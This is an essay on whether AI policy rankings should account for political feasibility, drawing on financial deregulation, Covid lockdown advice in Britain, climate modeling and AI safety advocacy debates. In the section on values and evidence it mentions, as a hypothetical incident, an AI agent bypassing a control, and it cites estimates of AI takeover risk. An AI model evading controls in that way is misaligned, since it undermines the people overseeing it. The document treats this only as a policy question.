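A law can also change who has power when the next law comes up. In *Economics versus Politics*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2013) model this over two periods. In the first, a government has some freedom to choose a policy. That policy makes some groups richer or better organized and weakens others, and the new balance of power determines what the government does in the second period. A reform that does good at first can therefore do harm overall.

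One of their cases, drawn from a book by Simon Johnson and James Kwak, is financial deregulation in the United States. After the Great Depression, the US government kept banks from operating across state lines and separated commercial banks from investment banks. Many of these rules made little economic sense, and researchers found that lifting some of them sped up growth. Deregulation started small, with the end of fixed commissions on stock trades in 1975 and of limits on savings interest in 1980. At that time, the financial industry was strong enough to block new rules but not to get all the deregulation it wanted.

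Between 1980 and 2005, the financial industry's profits rose by 800% after inflation, compared with 250% for other industries. Its political donations rose from $61 million in 1990 to $260 million in 2006, when the next largest donor, the health care industry, gave $100 million. Congress relaxed the limits on interstate banking in 1994 and removed most of the remaining barriers between commercial and investment banks in 1999. The government also failed to regulate risky new products such as credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's failure to pay. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that all this encouraged the excessive risk-taking that contributed to the financial crisis of 2007–2008. An economist who had judged the early reforms only by their effects on the economy would have greatly underestimated their harm.

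The case does not prove that deregulation caused the industry's political success. The industry also gained influence because people moved between Wall Street and government jobs, and because academic studies favored deregulation. Acemoglu and Robinson call their examples "mainly illustrative" and say they don't want a general bias against good economic policy. They chose cases that fit their argument, so the cases don't show how often a reform has such consequences.

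Suppose, for example, that a license for AI developers would prevent 10 of every 100 incidents but cost so much that only the three richest developers could afford it. With fewer competitors, those three would have more money to fight a later liability law that would prevent 30. If the license cut the law's chance of passing from 40% to 10%, the expected number of incidents prevented by the law would fall by 0.3 × 30 = 9, leaving the license with a net gain of only 1. A lighter rule that prevented 4 incidents and did not affect later politics would rank higher.

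Acemoglu and Robinson's argument is a reason to consider politics, but not to multiply a policy's value by its chance of adoption. Powerful groups can often get the laws that benefit them, so an ordinary feasibility adjustment might have raised the rank of financial deregulation, whereas their argument would have counted against it.

Skeptics can reply that nobody can forecast politics two steps ahead, and that an analyst could use such forecasts to justify almost any ranking. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that much work remains, but they think analysts can at least identify the policies that need closer study, which are those that favor already dominant groups. An analyst of AI laws could ask which companies would gain money or lose competitors under each law, which is easier to predict than what Congress will do in ten years.

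Adopting a policy can also provoke a backlash that undoes it. In December 1971, Ghana's prime minister, Kofi Busia, signed an agreement with the International Monetary Fund that included a 44% devaluation of the currency. Economists at the Fund saw the devaluation as a necessary correction, but the overvalued currency had kept imports cheap for city dwellers whose support Busia needed. Riots followed, and two weeks after the announcement, the army overthrew Busia and reversed the devaluation. A policy with determined opponents may be much less likely to last than to pass.

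### Ambitious demands and credibility

Some people who work on AI policy worry about advocates asking for too much. They often discuss this in terms of the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people take seriously at a given time. In theory, a radical demand can widen the window and make a moderate one look reasonable. Trevor Levin thinks the AI safety community relies too heavily on this theory. He argues that radical proposals can also make their advocates, their allies and their ideas look unreasonable, particularly to policymakers who have little time and judge proposals by credibility and expert agreement. In his view, the more effective groups in Washington tend to look for small wins that are good in themselves and leave less to ask for later. Another participant in the discussion added that extreme proposals can mobilize people who already oppose AI safety policies.

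Stephen Clare reaches a similar conclusion from British housing politics. He writes that the most effective opponents of housebuilding there campaign to protect the countryside rather than to halt building, and have helped create a planning system in which developers struggle to get permission to build. Clare suggests that campaigners for a pause in AI development could instead ask governments to make companies prove that a new model is safe before releasing it, with requirements such as independent audits and public risk reports. He expects this to be easier to enact than a pause and closer to what most people worried about AI want, which is safe progress.

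One critic replied that if nobody yet knows how to prove a model safe, Clare's rule requiring such proof amounts to a pause. If so, the two policies might have almost the same effect but different chances of adoption, because fewer people object to requiring proof of safety than to a pause. It would then be important for analysts to specify how advocates will present a policy. But companies can also work out the rule's effect, and may fight it as hard as they would a pause.

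The evidence on both sides is thin, and Levin says he knows of little systematic research. Pollsters who responded to Clare's essay estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it, while 70% thought AI should be regulated and 21% did not. The 19-point gap in support partly reflects how the questions were asked, because 20% chose a neutral answer on the pause. Among people who took a side, 67% supported a pause and 77% supported regulation. These results fit Clare's view that it is easier to win support for regulation, but they also show substantial public support for a pause. The polling didn't measure how legislators react to people who propose one.

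Some evidence also favors ambitious demands. Levin's critics cite research on a "radical flank effect", in which radical activists increase public support for moderate demands, though they acknowledge that other studies suggest the opposite. They also cite experiments on anchoring, in which a high first number pulls later judgments toward it. Psychologists have replicated this effect many times, but it may not carry over from shoppers judging prices to senators judging bills. Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, demanded net-zero British emissions by 2025. One of Clare's critics credits such demands with bringing the more moderate target of 2050 into the mainstream, but the sequence of events alone can't show that the protests caused the change.

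Past campaigns against other technologies are just as hard to interpret. Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops had success while attacking the technologies openly, which is evidence against softening the message. Housing may also be a poor comparison for AI, since construction companies are much less powerful than AI companies and governments don't compete with foreign rivals to build houses.

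The effect of a demand on credibility matters most to a campaign. Suppose a campaign for a license that would prevent 60 of every 100 incidents raises the license's chance of adoption by one percentage point. That prevents an expected 0.6 incidents per 100. If the campaign also makes its advocates look unreasonable and lowers Policy A's chance from 20% to 15%, the net gain falls to 0.1. If it instead makes A look moderate and raises A's chance to 25%, the gain rises to 1.1. The evidence is too weak for an analyst to say which is more likely. A public body that lists a license first because of its effect size isn't demanding one, so it has less reason to worry about looking radical than a campaign group that publishes the same list.

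### What policymakers look for in research

Analysts have more reason to spend time on politics if policymakers want more than effect estimates. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos tested whether they do in *What policymakers want* (2026), a study for the People Lab, a Harvard research group. In November 2025, they emailed American city and county employees and received 1,713 responses, a response rate of 0.7%. They used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies many features of an option to measure how much each one affects people's choices.

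Each participant saw four tables, each comparing two invented evaluations of programs to reduce evictions, youth crime or employee burnout. The tables described 15 features, including effect size, evaluation method, cost and political context. Participants said which program, if either, they would recommend for a pilot test or full implementation. The figures below show how much each change raised the chance of a recommendation.

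| Change in the description | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| From no effect to a large effect | 28 |
| From an unfavorable to a favorable political context | 8.9 |
| From high to low cost | 5.7 |
| From needing new processes to using existing ones | 5.4 |
| From a statistically insignificant to a significant result | 4.2 |
| From 20 to 5,000 people in the study | 3.2 |
| From a focus group to a randomized experiment | 2.2 |

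Effect size mattered more than three times as much as any other factor. Political context mattered more than study quality, and the 2.2 points added by a randomized experiment were not statistically significant. Participants gave a large effect about the same weight whether it came from a focus group or an experiment. They also rated programs with large effects as better studied, although the researchers had assigned the study methods at random.

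Most estimates of the effects of AI policies are expert judgments, but a policymaker who reads that audits would prevent 10 of every 100 incidents may trust that number as much as the result of a trial. Wording can also matter. Study participants were over 10 points more likely to recommend a program with a large effect when a table gave the effect as a percentage change instead of a change in percentage points. A law that cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 12% to 6% may therefore win more support if the analyst calls this a 50% reduction rather than a fall of six percentage points.

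Policy research rarely gives policymakers the political information they use. Researchers who used a language model to classify 15,995 policy research documents found that fewer than 12% mentioned political context, while about 88% described the evaluation method. They caution that the model's classifications may be unreliable, but errors alone are unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

The experiment's sample limits how far its results apply to AI legislation. Only 2.5% of participants were elected officials, and 71.5% were Democrats or leaned that way. Because so few people replied, those who did may have been unusually interested in research. They were also choosing programs for an imaginary city, so a wrong guess about the council would have no consequences for them. A senator who must face voters and AI companies after supporting an audit law might give politics more weight than the participants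 did.

The results are a good reason to tell policymakers about political support, but they don't show that analysts should include it in a policy's rank. In the experiment, political context had its own line in the table, and participants decided for themselves how much it mattered. Lowering the effect estimates for political opposition as well would have counted that opposition twice.

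## Reasons to leave politics out of the ranking

Some arguments against adjusting a ranking for feasibility are about who can best judge which policies can pass, and others are about how including a political forecast affects the ranking.

### A division of labor

The economist Milton Friedman thought economists should say what ought to be done instead of predicting what is politically feasible and recommending that. His *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1966) starts from John Neville Keynes's distinction among a positive science, which studies what is; a normative science, which studies what ought to be; and an art, which gives rules for reaching a chosen end. An estimate of how many incidents an audit law would prevent and a forecast that Congress will reject the law are both positive claims, so this distinction alone can't show that analysts should leave out the forecast.

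A better reason is that analysts may be bad at political forecasts and have no special authority to make them. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market research group, took this position in its preface to W. H. Hutt's *Politically Impossible* (1971). Its editor added that economists who worry about feasibility may stop investigating a policy because people consider it impossible, rightly or wrongly. Hutt proposed that economists present the best policy first, then a version diluted by political judgment. If a government chose the second, everyone could see that politicians had made that choice.

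Hutt was willing for economists to discuss politics. He thought that those who believed wage cuts would reduce unemployment in the 1930s should have said so and described what would be needed to bring the cuts about. They could then have explained why they expected voters to refuse, though with no more authority than any other citizen.

The argument from competence is strongest when the reader is a legislator. A senator knows her colleagues better than an analyst does, but she probably can't estimate how many attacks an audit would prevent. The argument is weaker for a funder with no political contacts, who may need the analyst's forecast. Politicians can also be wrong about politics. In American surveys, they misjudged opinion in their own districts.

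### Philbrook's argument against "realism"

Philbrook (1953), in *'Realism' in Policy Espousal*, gives a more thorough argument. Clarence Philbrook, an economist at the University of North Carolina, asked what critics could mean by calling an economist's advice "unrealistic". He took them to mean that the advice requires changes in things that the adviser has to treat as fixed. He accepted that this is sometimes a fair criticism, so he needed to work out which things an adviser should treat as fixed. He started with the position that a "realist" would find safest and relaxed it step by step:

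1. An adviser who treated everything as fixed, including people's attitudes, could only forecast events. Advice would be pointless.
2. The adviser must therefore treat something as changeable. The most cautious choice is the decisions of officials who already have some discretion.
3. Most important changes also require many people to change their minds. Anyone who thinks consensus should come before political action must try to persuade them, so attitudes are changeable too.
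4. Nobody can try to change every attitude, so the adviser may ask which advice is likely to succeed. But likelihood can't be the only test, because advice that is certain to succeed may be worthless.
5. The adviser must therefore also judge how desirable each change would be.
6. This leaves the "realist" with one plausible position, which is to weight each piece of advice both by the desirability of the change and by the probability that the advice will take effect.

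The position in step 6 is close to the expected-value rule. The main difference is that Philbrook's probability is the chance that a piece of advice makes a difference, while political feasibility is the chance that a policy passes.

Philbrook questions whether an adviser has to choose between recommending the best policy and recommending a feasible one. An economist can advise a central bank on how to use its present powers while also saying that a different banking system would be better. Similarly, an analyst could rank a license for frontier developers first and still help to draft a voluntary standard. The two conflict only if supporting one destroys the analyst's influence over the other, for example because officials listen only to people who support their program. Philbrook wants "realists" to show that such a conflict exists in each case.

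He then raises six objections to using probability even where the conflict is real. One is that probability and desirability have no common scale, so advice that serves an evil end could outscore advice that serves a good one. He imagines a German under Hitler who expects the state to bayonet 100,000 Jews to death. The German could suggest a less brutal method of killing, which the authorities might accept, or oppose the killing altogether, probably without effect. Philbrook thinks it would be absurd to call opposing the killing unrealistic. Multiplying effect by probability doesn't answer him, since suggesting the less brutal method could still score higher. An analyst could reply that the example depends on complicity in a crime, which a weak AI standard doesn't normally involve.

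Two more objections concern the probabilities themselves. Most advice works indirectly, through teaching, speeches and conversation, so its effects are very hard to predict. Philbrook also doubts that such probabilities mean anything, because an idea may go no further than one person or may spread to thousands. This second objection is weaker now than it was in 1953, because forecasters publish dated probabilities for bills and score the results. But those scores don't test estimates of how much a campaign adds to a bill's chances, which are closer to what Philbrook had in mind.

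Philbrook also asks what would happen if every adviser followed the rule. Suppose five advisers all think mandatory audits are the best policy, but each will recommend them only after two of the others do. All five wait, so none recommends audits. Philbrook expects that advisers following the rule would generally end up supporting the status quo, and he objects on ethical grounds to any rule that works only if most people ignore it. The problem is serious where advisers have a lot of influence. But where voters, party leaders and companies largely determine the outcome, an adviser can forecast what they will do without waiting for other advisers.

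Philbrook's last objection is that the rule requires concealment, because the adviser believes one policy is best but says, or lets others believe, that another is. This is a strong objection to an unlabeled adjusted ranking, because a reader who sees Policy B above Policy A will naturally think the analyst considers B the better law. It is much weaker if the analyst explains the adjustment. Philbrook concludes that the only serious way to defend a policy is to maintain that it is good. His arguments support a narrower conclusion, that an analyst should not disguise a political forecast as a judgment of merit.

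### What a single score hides

Even an analyst who explains the adjustment may publish only the combined score, and nobody can split that score back into effect and feasibility. Two very different policies could have the same expected value as Policy A, which is in the top row:

| Incidents prevented per 100 | Chance of adoption | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
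| 2.5 | 80% | 2.0 |

A legislator with the deciding vote should strongly prefer the policy in the top row, which would prevent four times as many incidents as the one in the bottom row, but she can't tell them apart by their scores because both are 2.0. A reader who has only the score also can't update it when politics changes. If public anger after an attack doubled the chance of adopting the policy in the top row, its expected value would rise to 4.0, while the value of the one in the bottom row could not exceed 2.5 even if its adoption became certain.

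A weighted sum has the same problem. With equal weights, a policy with a scaled effect of 1 and a 20% chance scores 0.60, the same as one with a scaled effect of 0.4 and an 80% chance.

Supporters of adjusting for feasibility can fairly reply that ranking by effect alone also loses information, because it leaves out the chance of adoption. An analyst can avoid both losses by publishing effect and chance of adoption as separate numbers. If a summary has room for only one, there is a case for giving the effect, which legislators usually find harder to estimate themselves.

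### Discounting the same policy twice

To see how far double discounting can distort a ranking, suppose an analyst publishes the expected values of A and B as 2.0 and 1.6. A legislator mistakes these for effect sizes and multiplies each by the policy's chance of adoption:

A: 2.0 × 0.20 = 10 × 0.20² = 0.4

B: 1.6 × 0.80 = 2 × 0.80² = 1.28

B now scores more than three times as high as A, although A has the higher expected value. Double discounting also raises A's break-even probability from 16% to about 36%, the value of p at which 10p² = 1.28. If A's true chance is between 16% and 36%, the legislator will rank the two policies in the wrong order.

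The error from discounting twice for political feasibility is largest for ambitious policies with poor prospects. In the simulated ranking by Le and colleagues, the robocall ban scored about ten times as high as the equally effective license for frontier training. Discounting both policies again would raise that ratio to about 105.

Political feasibility can also be counted more than once without any arithmetic. Experts may not mention measures they consider unrealistic, an analyst may mark down those that remain, and an official may then cut the least popular ones from a shortlist. Each of them might be making a sensible allowance for politics without knowing that the others have made one.

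A reader may also make the opposite error, assuming that an effect-only ranking already accounts for politics and so making no allowance for it. If A's chance were only 10%, its expected value would be 1.0, below B's 1.6, but this reader would see effects of 10 and 2 and choose A. We don't know which error is more common. The experiment with city and county employees gives some reason to worry more about double discounting, since participants allowed for politics on their own.

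### When opposition lowers a policy's rank

An adjusted ranking can also reward a policy's opponents. Suppose developers announce a campaign against A, and analysts lower its chance of adoption from 20% to 15%. A's expected value falls to 1.5, so it ranks below B. The developers have not shown that audits fail to prevent incidents, but a funder who follows the ranking will move money from A to B. Losing that money may further reduce A's chance of adoption.

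Strategic infeasibility occurs when opponents make a policy look hopeless, partly so that others will give up on it. Opponents can do this without being certain they will defeat the policy, as long as analysts and potential allies believe they will. The sociologist Helmut Schoeck described something similar in a 1957 speech, which appears in *Mission Politically Impossible* (2019). He defined the politically possible as whatever one's opponents will put up with, and thought nobody could know this before trying. He said American legislators who investigated labor unions that year were amazed that they could challenge powerful unions without immediate punishment. Commentators in the late 1920s also thought Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, could not be repealed, but it ended in 1933.

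Schoeck also recalled a forecast that was too optimistic, so his cases don't show that forecasts are usually too pessimistic. In 1954 he asked leading sociologists and anthropologists whether the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools would cause disturbances in the South. They wrongly told him that everything would be calm.

In a similar argument among AI policy advocates, one of Trevor Levin's critics warned that industry and its allies often make sensible regulation sound radical or authoritarian, then urge everyone to support something that isn't a real policy. Levin replied that people could accuse the opponents of any proposal of this, and that groups with radical demands also have financial and social incentives to play down practical obstacles. An analyst should therefore be as careful with an advocate's claim that a license is achievable as with a company's claim that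 it is impossible.

Companies have more opportunities to make their case to policymakers than civil society groups or academics do. The 2026 post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites figures from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, on 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023. Industry had 84 of these meetings, including 10 for Google, while civil society had 12 and academics had one. The figures measure access rather than influence, and they are several years old.

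In the more recent case of the Illinois audit law, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while TechNet objected to the audits. Companies can therefore raise a policy's rank as well as lower it when the ranking is adjusted for feasibility. If a developer's support raised B's chance from 80% to 95% and its opposition cut A's from 20% to 18%, B would overtake A by 1.9 to 1.8. The ranking would then favor the law the developer preferred, even though the estimates of the laws' effects hadn't changed.

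The main reply is that strategic opposition is still real. Leaving it out of a ranking won't stop a company from lobbying, and a campaign that ignores it will waste money. Opponents can also attack an effect estimate, for example by paying for studies that find audits useless. But other researchers can test those studies, whereas a believable threat to lobby is enough to change a political forecast. This is a good reason to keep the effect estimate visible while still telling campaigners about the opposition.

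### Feasibility as something to change

A low chance of adoption can also be a reason to campaign. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2024) reproduces a passage in which the economist Friedrich Hayek accepted that politicians, and economists who advise them on concrete measures, must take public opinion as given. But he thought academic economists had a duty to consider every alternative, however remote it seemed, because their discussions shape opinion in the long run. In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), Hayek argued that socialists had gained influence by being willing to describe an ideal society, and he urged liberals to do the same.

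Hayek distinguishes between two jobs, which limits how far his argument supports ranking policies by their effects alone. An analyst advising on a bill for this session should treat most opinions as fixed, but one comparing policies for the next 20 years should not.

These writers also had something to gain from the argument. Philbrook was treasurer from 1959 to 1969 of the Mont Pelerin Society, the free-market group that Hayek founded, according to Econ Journal Watch's *Clarence Philbrook*. Hutt's examples of good policies were unpopular. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and people who favor much stricter regulation now use it too. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2025 that people who fear disaster from AI should state the danger plainly instead of softening it for their audience.

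The 2026 post on political will applies the idea to policymakers. Its author objects to treating political will as "a fixed variable rather than a strategic lever". The author runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy and advises readers to discount the argument accordingly. By the author's estimate, most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. If so, many of them have never considered strict policies, and their current views are weak evidence of what they would accept after hearing the case.

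The post's best evidence of change is that 40 current members of the US Congress have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. That number has doubled about every five and a half months. Growth can hardly continue at that rate, since it would reach all 535 members in about 21 months. Discussing a danger also takes much less commitment than voting for a law, and the author counts only about three members who push for safety even when doing so hurts them somewhat.

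Some advocates may help keep feasibility low by leaving specific risks out of their messages. The author describes a joint submission to an international consultation from around ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" that AI must not cross. The groups named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because they feared that officials who disagreed about one would dismiss the whole submission. This was a defensible choice for a first contact, as the author acknowledges. But officials can't become concerned about a danger that nobody mentions to them, and analysts may then take their lack of concern as evidence that a strong policy is infeasible.

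The gain from a strong international agreement with real enforcement could be very large. The post cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who first estimated that such an agreement would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%, then revised the 7% to about 19%. On the revised numbers, raising the chance of an agreement by one percentage point would lower the risk by 0.26 percentage points. These are one researcher's tentative guesses, and the revision reduced the estimated benefit by almost a third.

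The evidence on persuasion is less encouraging. The author cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The author concludes that advocates need to repeat their message often and through many independent voices, but a skeptic could conclude that most campaigns fail. A more hopeful example comes from Canada, where one campaigner from the group ControlAI got members of parliament from several parties to sign a statement. The statement led to hearings on the risk from superintelligence, which are progress but fall short of a law.

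If an analyst reports only that policy A has a 20% chance of adoption today, readers may treat that figure as permanent and never start the campaign that could change it. Supporters of adjusting the ranking for feasibility can address much of this problem by forecasting a policy's chance both with and without a long campaign, though the forecast with a campaign is harder, particularly over ten years.

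### Whether an effect-only ranking is neutral

Leaving out the chance of adoption doesn't remove every political judgment from a ranking. An anonymous reviewer of Hutt's book in *The Economist* in 1971 objected that nobody can identify the best economic policy without deciding, for example, whether inflation is worse than unemployment, so advice without any political opinion would be no advice at all. The reviewer also pointed out that Hutt's own "economically desirable" policies included abolishing the welfare state and progressive income tax, which many economists would reject. Hutt replied that economic theory was as value-free as a corkscrew and that people could still disagree about priorities. He wanted economists to state their political assumptions and to describe both the ideal policy and what might be acceptable.

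The economist James Buchanan similarly complained in a letter that Friedman talked as if he were telling people what they should want (quoted in Econlib's *Defending Milton Friedman from James Buchanan and Peter Boettke*). An analyst who claims to have set politics aside can make the same mistake without noticing.

Values can enter a ranking through the choice of which harm to count. Suppose policy A would prevent 10 of every 100 serious incidents, mostly data leaks, while a license would prevent only one, but that one would have killed thousands of people. Policy A ranks first by incidents prevented, but the license ranks first by deaths prevented. Both rankings consider only the policies' effects, and data can't settle which one an analyst should publish.

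Values also affect how analysts handle weak evidence. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists have to consider the consequences of being wrong when they decide how much evidence is enough. For example, an analyst may have to decide whether to count an ambiguous event, in which an AI agent bypassed a control, as a serious incident. Counting a harmless event could lead to needless regulation, and dismissing a real warning could leave people in danger, so how much evidence to require depends partly on which mistake is worse. But Douglas doesn't think wanting a claim to be true is a reason to accept it. Fear of a catastrophe can justify acting on weaker evidence that audits work, but it isn't evidence that they work.

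An analyst who ranks policies only by their effect must still choose which harm to count, which is a good objection to presenting the ranking as purely technical. It is a weaker argument for including the chance of adoption, because that chance is a forecast, not a value. Choosing which harm to count doesn't oblige the analyst to lower a policy's score because a company opposes it. If the analyst states the choice, readers who dislike it can ask for another ranking.

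Compliance and the baseline are harder to separate from politics. Suppose A's estimate of 10 assumes that every developer obeys the audit law, while Policy C would prevent 8 incidents through the government's own work. If A's effect is proportional to compliance, A falls behind C once compliance drops below 80%. Compliance depends partly on whether officials are willing to punish powerful companies. The post on political will cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, as a law with little strong enforcement, and warns that the EU's AI Act could be enforced just as weakly. An analyst who ignores this possibility will overestimate the effect of laws that need a determined regulator.

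The baseline can depend on politics too. If the Illinois law leads developers to hire auditors for all their American operations, a federal audit law will add less than it otherwise would. So an analyst can't estimate the federal law's effect without predicting whether Illinois will keep and enforce its own.

Opponents of adjusting a ranking for political feasibility can reply that the estimate of a policy's effect should include forecasts of what would happen with and without the policy, but not the chance of its adoption. This distinction works in principle, but companies that resist a law before it passes may also resist complying with it afterward. An analyst could keep politics out by assuming the same level of compliance for every policy, but this would favor the laws that companies find easiest to evade.

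## When political assumptions change the effect estimates

Assumptions about compliance are one of several ways political beliefs can enter an effect estimate without anyone choosing to include them. AI policy is too new to show how often this happens, but pandemic control and climate policy have longer records. In both fields, critics have accused experts of fitting their analysis to what they thought politics would allow. Critics say British advisers in early 2020 neglected strict measures because they thought the public would refuse them. Climate modelers are accused of the opposite error, choosing optimistic assumptions because governments wanted to hear that their target was still achievable.

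### What British advisers modeled

The best-known version of the British story comes from Dominic Cummings, Prime Minister Boris Johnson's chief adviser at the time. *Coronavirus* (2021), by the House of Commons Health and Social Care and Science and Technology Committees, records his evidence. Cummings said that officials and scientists had wrongly believed the British public would not accept a lockdown. He also said that when he and others told Johnson on March 14, 2020, that a lockdown was necessary, SAGE had not modeled one. SAGE is the group of scientists that advises British ministers in an emergency. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the official inquiry's report on political decisions, points out that SAGE does not make policy.

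Neil Ferguson, an Imperial College London epidemiologist who sat on SAGE, gave a more complicated account in his first witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). China had imposed severe restrictions on January 23. When SAGE first discussed community measures for Britain on February 13, the papers before it covered only school and university closures, limits on mass gatherings, and masks. The aim was to delay the epidemic's peak. The papers did not cover suppression, which means making the epidemic shrink by reducing R (the average number of people each infected person infects) to below 1.

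On February 25, Ferguson's team showed SAGE a model of much stricter measures: six months of closed schools and universities, isolation for sick people and their households, a 25% cut in workplace contacts, and a 75% cut in contacts outside home, school and work. They reported that aggressive combinations of measures might push R below 1. Cummings was therefore wrong if he meant that SAGE had seen no model of anything like a lockdown. But even Report 9, the Imperial study of March 16 that many people credit with causing the lockdown, did not model a legal order to stay at home.

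Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer and SAGE's co-chair, responded that the strict combinations might push the epidemic into the autumn or winter, when hospitals would already be busy. The modelers had similarly said that transmission would resume once the measures ended. SAGE set the combinations aside because of this concern, which had little to do with public opinion. For the next two weeks, it asked mainly for options that would flatten the curve without causing a second peak.

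| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 13 | SAGE discusses school closures, limits on gatherings, and masks |
| February 25 | SAGE sees a model of much stricter combinations |
| March 9 | Italy announces a national lockdown |
| March 10 | SAGE's minutes call for weighing a measure's impact against what the public can "feasibly and safely adopt" |
| March 13 | The health service tells SAGE that it could not cope under any of the milder plans |
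| March 16 | SAGE agrees not to base its advice on whether the public will comply |
| March 23 | The British government announces a lockdown |

The minutes of March 10 and 16 are the best evidence that doubts about public compliance influenced the advice. On March 16, SAGE agreed to base its advice on the health service's needs and the modelling results, and described the evidence on compliance as "limited". It would hardly have needed to agree on this if compliance had played no part in its earlier advice. But the minutes don't show that these doubts kept anyone from running a model.

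The goal changed more than anything else between February 25 and March 16. The strictest package in Report 9 used the same cuts in contacts as the February model. In February, the team had warned that measures that worked too well would only postpone the epidemic, which made them look like a poor choice. In March, the team called suppression "the only viable strategy". Ferguson (2023), in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, explains that "viable" meant keeping hospitals from being overwhelmed, which the government had by then stated as its goal. He thinks SAGE might have reached its conclusion a little faster if ministers had stated that goal at the outset. A ranking can therefore change completely when the analyst changes which harm counts, even if each measure's estimated effect on transmission stays the same.

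### What Italy changed

Ferguson at first doubted both the effect of China's measures and their feasibility in Britain, and evidence from different countries settled the two doubts. He was skeptical that the measures could bring R below 1, but Chinese case data had persuaded him by the third week of February. Northern Italy's adoption of such measures in late February convinced him that Britain could introduce them too.

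He put this more bluntly in a December 2020 interview with *The Times*, which UnHerd (2020) quotes. He said the advisers had thought of lockdown as something for a communist state and believed "we couldn't get away with it in Europe", until Italy did it "and we realised we could." A first-person account among the exhibits of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) describes a similar change of mind. Its author had to question "my own prejudices about what was possible or acceptable", and believes that Italy's decision radically changed British attitudes.

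Both accounts are retrospective, and Ferguson's emails from the time show more doubt. On February 21, he warned Whitty and others that Britain might be "bounced" into copying Italy's response, which he then considered unsustainable. On March 10, the day after Italy announced its national lockdown, he wrote to an official in Johnson's office that nobody knew whether Britain could keep up such policies for the many months before a vaccine arrived. Italy had shown that a European democracy could start a lockdown, but its lockdown was too recent to show how long people would put up with one.

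### Disagreement about the cause

The Commons committees blamed a degree of "groupthink" shared by scientists and ministers. They thought it may have been reasonable to expect the public to have limited patience with such harsh restrictions, but people complied more fully and for longer than the advisers had anticipated. The committees concluded that if a belief that people would not comply delayed the lockdown, it was "a poor guide to policy", but they did not establish that it caused the delay.

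Ferguson denies that there was groupthink. He says SAGE's meeting summaries emphasized agreement more than differences of opinion. He points to other causes, including the enormous cost of suppression, which may have made scientists want more certainty before recommending it, and the lack of a systematic comparison of the costs of acting and not acting. British pandemic plans had also never aimed to keep demand within hospital capacity. The planners had assumed, sometimes without saying so, that doctors would ration care drastically.

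The official inquiry puts more weight on how little was known about the virus's spread. According to Hugh Pym of the BBC, its report found that containment had failed by March 12, but that the experts did not advise a change of policy because they didn't know how widely the virus was spreading. The report also found that Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment. That is also a political consideration, though it concerns Britain's position among other governments rather than its citizens' patience. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports the inquiry's finding that by the time the government first considered a mandatory lockdown, it was too late to avoid one.

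Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist, thinks the missing options were alternatives to lockdown. Simmons reports in *The Spectator* that Woolhouse told the inquiry lockdown was disproportionate and unsustainable, and that the government had failed to ask modelers for anything different. Ferguson says his team did model one alternative in April 2020, shielding older people while younger ones lived normally, and found that hospitals would be overwhelmed even if the shielding were more than 80% effective. Whoever is right about shielding, assumptions about what governments will consider can exclude lenient policies as well as strict ones.

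The documents support a weaker claim than Cummings's. Doubts about the public were probably one of several reasons SAGE was slow to recommend measures it had already seen modeled.

### How doubts about compliance change an estimate

A small disagreement about compliance with a policy can produce a large disagreement about its effect. Ferguson et al.'s Report 9 assumed that without controls each infected person would infect between 2 and 2.6 others, a number called R. At 2.6, a policy has to cut transmission by 1 − 1/2.6, or about 62%, to bring R below 1. Suppose a strict policy would cut transmission by 80% if everyone complied, and that its effect is proportional to compliance. With 85% compliance, R falls to about 0.83 and the epidemic shrinks. With 70%, R is about 1.14 and the epidemic keeps growing. Two advisers who differ only in how much compliance they expect could therefore disagree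 about whether the policy would stop the epidemic or only slow it.

The break-even compliance rate in this example is 62 ÷ 80, or about 77%. Ferguson's team later estimated that the uncontrolled figure was closer to 2.8 to 3. At 3, the break-even rate rises to about 83%. Reporting this rate shows readers how much depends on a guess about behavior.

An effect estimate should include compliance as long as somebody can give a reason for the figure. On March 9, Whitty asked Ferguson whether sick people should isolate for 7 days or 14. Ferguson thought the longer period would add little, because most people would be far less infectious after a week of symptoms. He also thought fewer people might stick to it. The origin of the claim that the public would soon tire of a lockdown was much less clear. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the Commons committees that it was "the clear advice".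 But Hallett cites the advice on "behavioural fatigue" as an example of poor accountability, because SAGE's behavioral scientists worked alongside separate teams in the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate modelers faced the opposite charge. They use computer models of the economy and energy system to find the cheapest way to meet a temperature target. Governments had agreed to keep warming below 2°C, but emissions kept rising. In *Climate Advisers Must Maintain Integrity* (2015), Oliver Geden, a German political scientist, accused advisers of giving in to pressure to keep the target looking attainable. In 2007, the IPCC had reported that emissions would have to peak by 2015. Its next report, in 2014, included scenarios in which warming stayed below 2°C even though emissions were higher in 2030 than in 2014.

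Much of the difference came from negative emissions, meaning methods that take carbon dioxide out of the air. Modelers relied mainly on growing crops, burning them for energy and storing the carbon underground, which nobody had done at close to the necessary scale. A model that includes this can let the world emit too much now and remove the excess later. Kevin Anderson, a British climate scientist, reported in *Duality in Climate Science* (2015) that 344 of 400 scenarios with at least an even chance of staying below 2°C relied on large-scale negative emissions. In the other 56, emissions peaked around 2010, although real emissions had not. Anderson thought that modelers were censoring themselves to fit the prevailing politics and economics.

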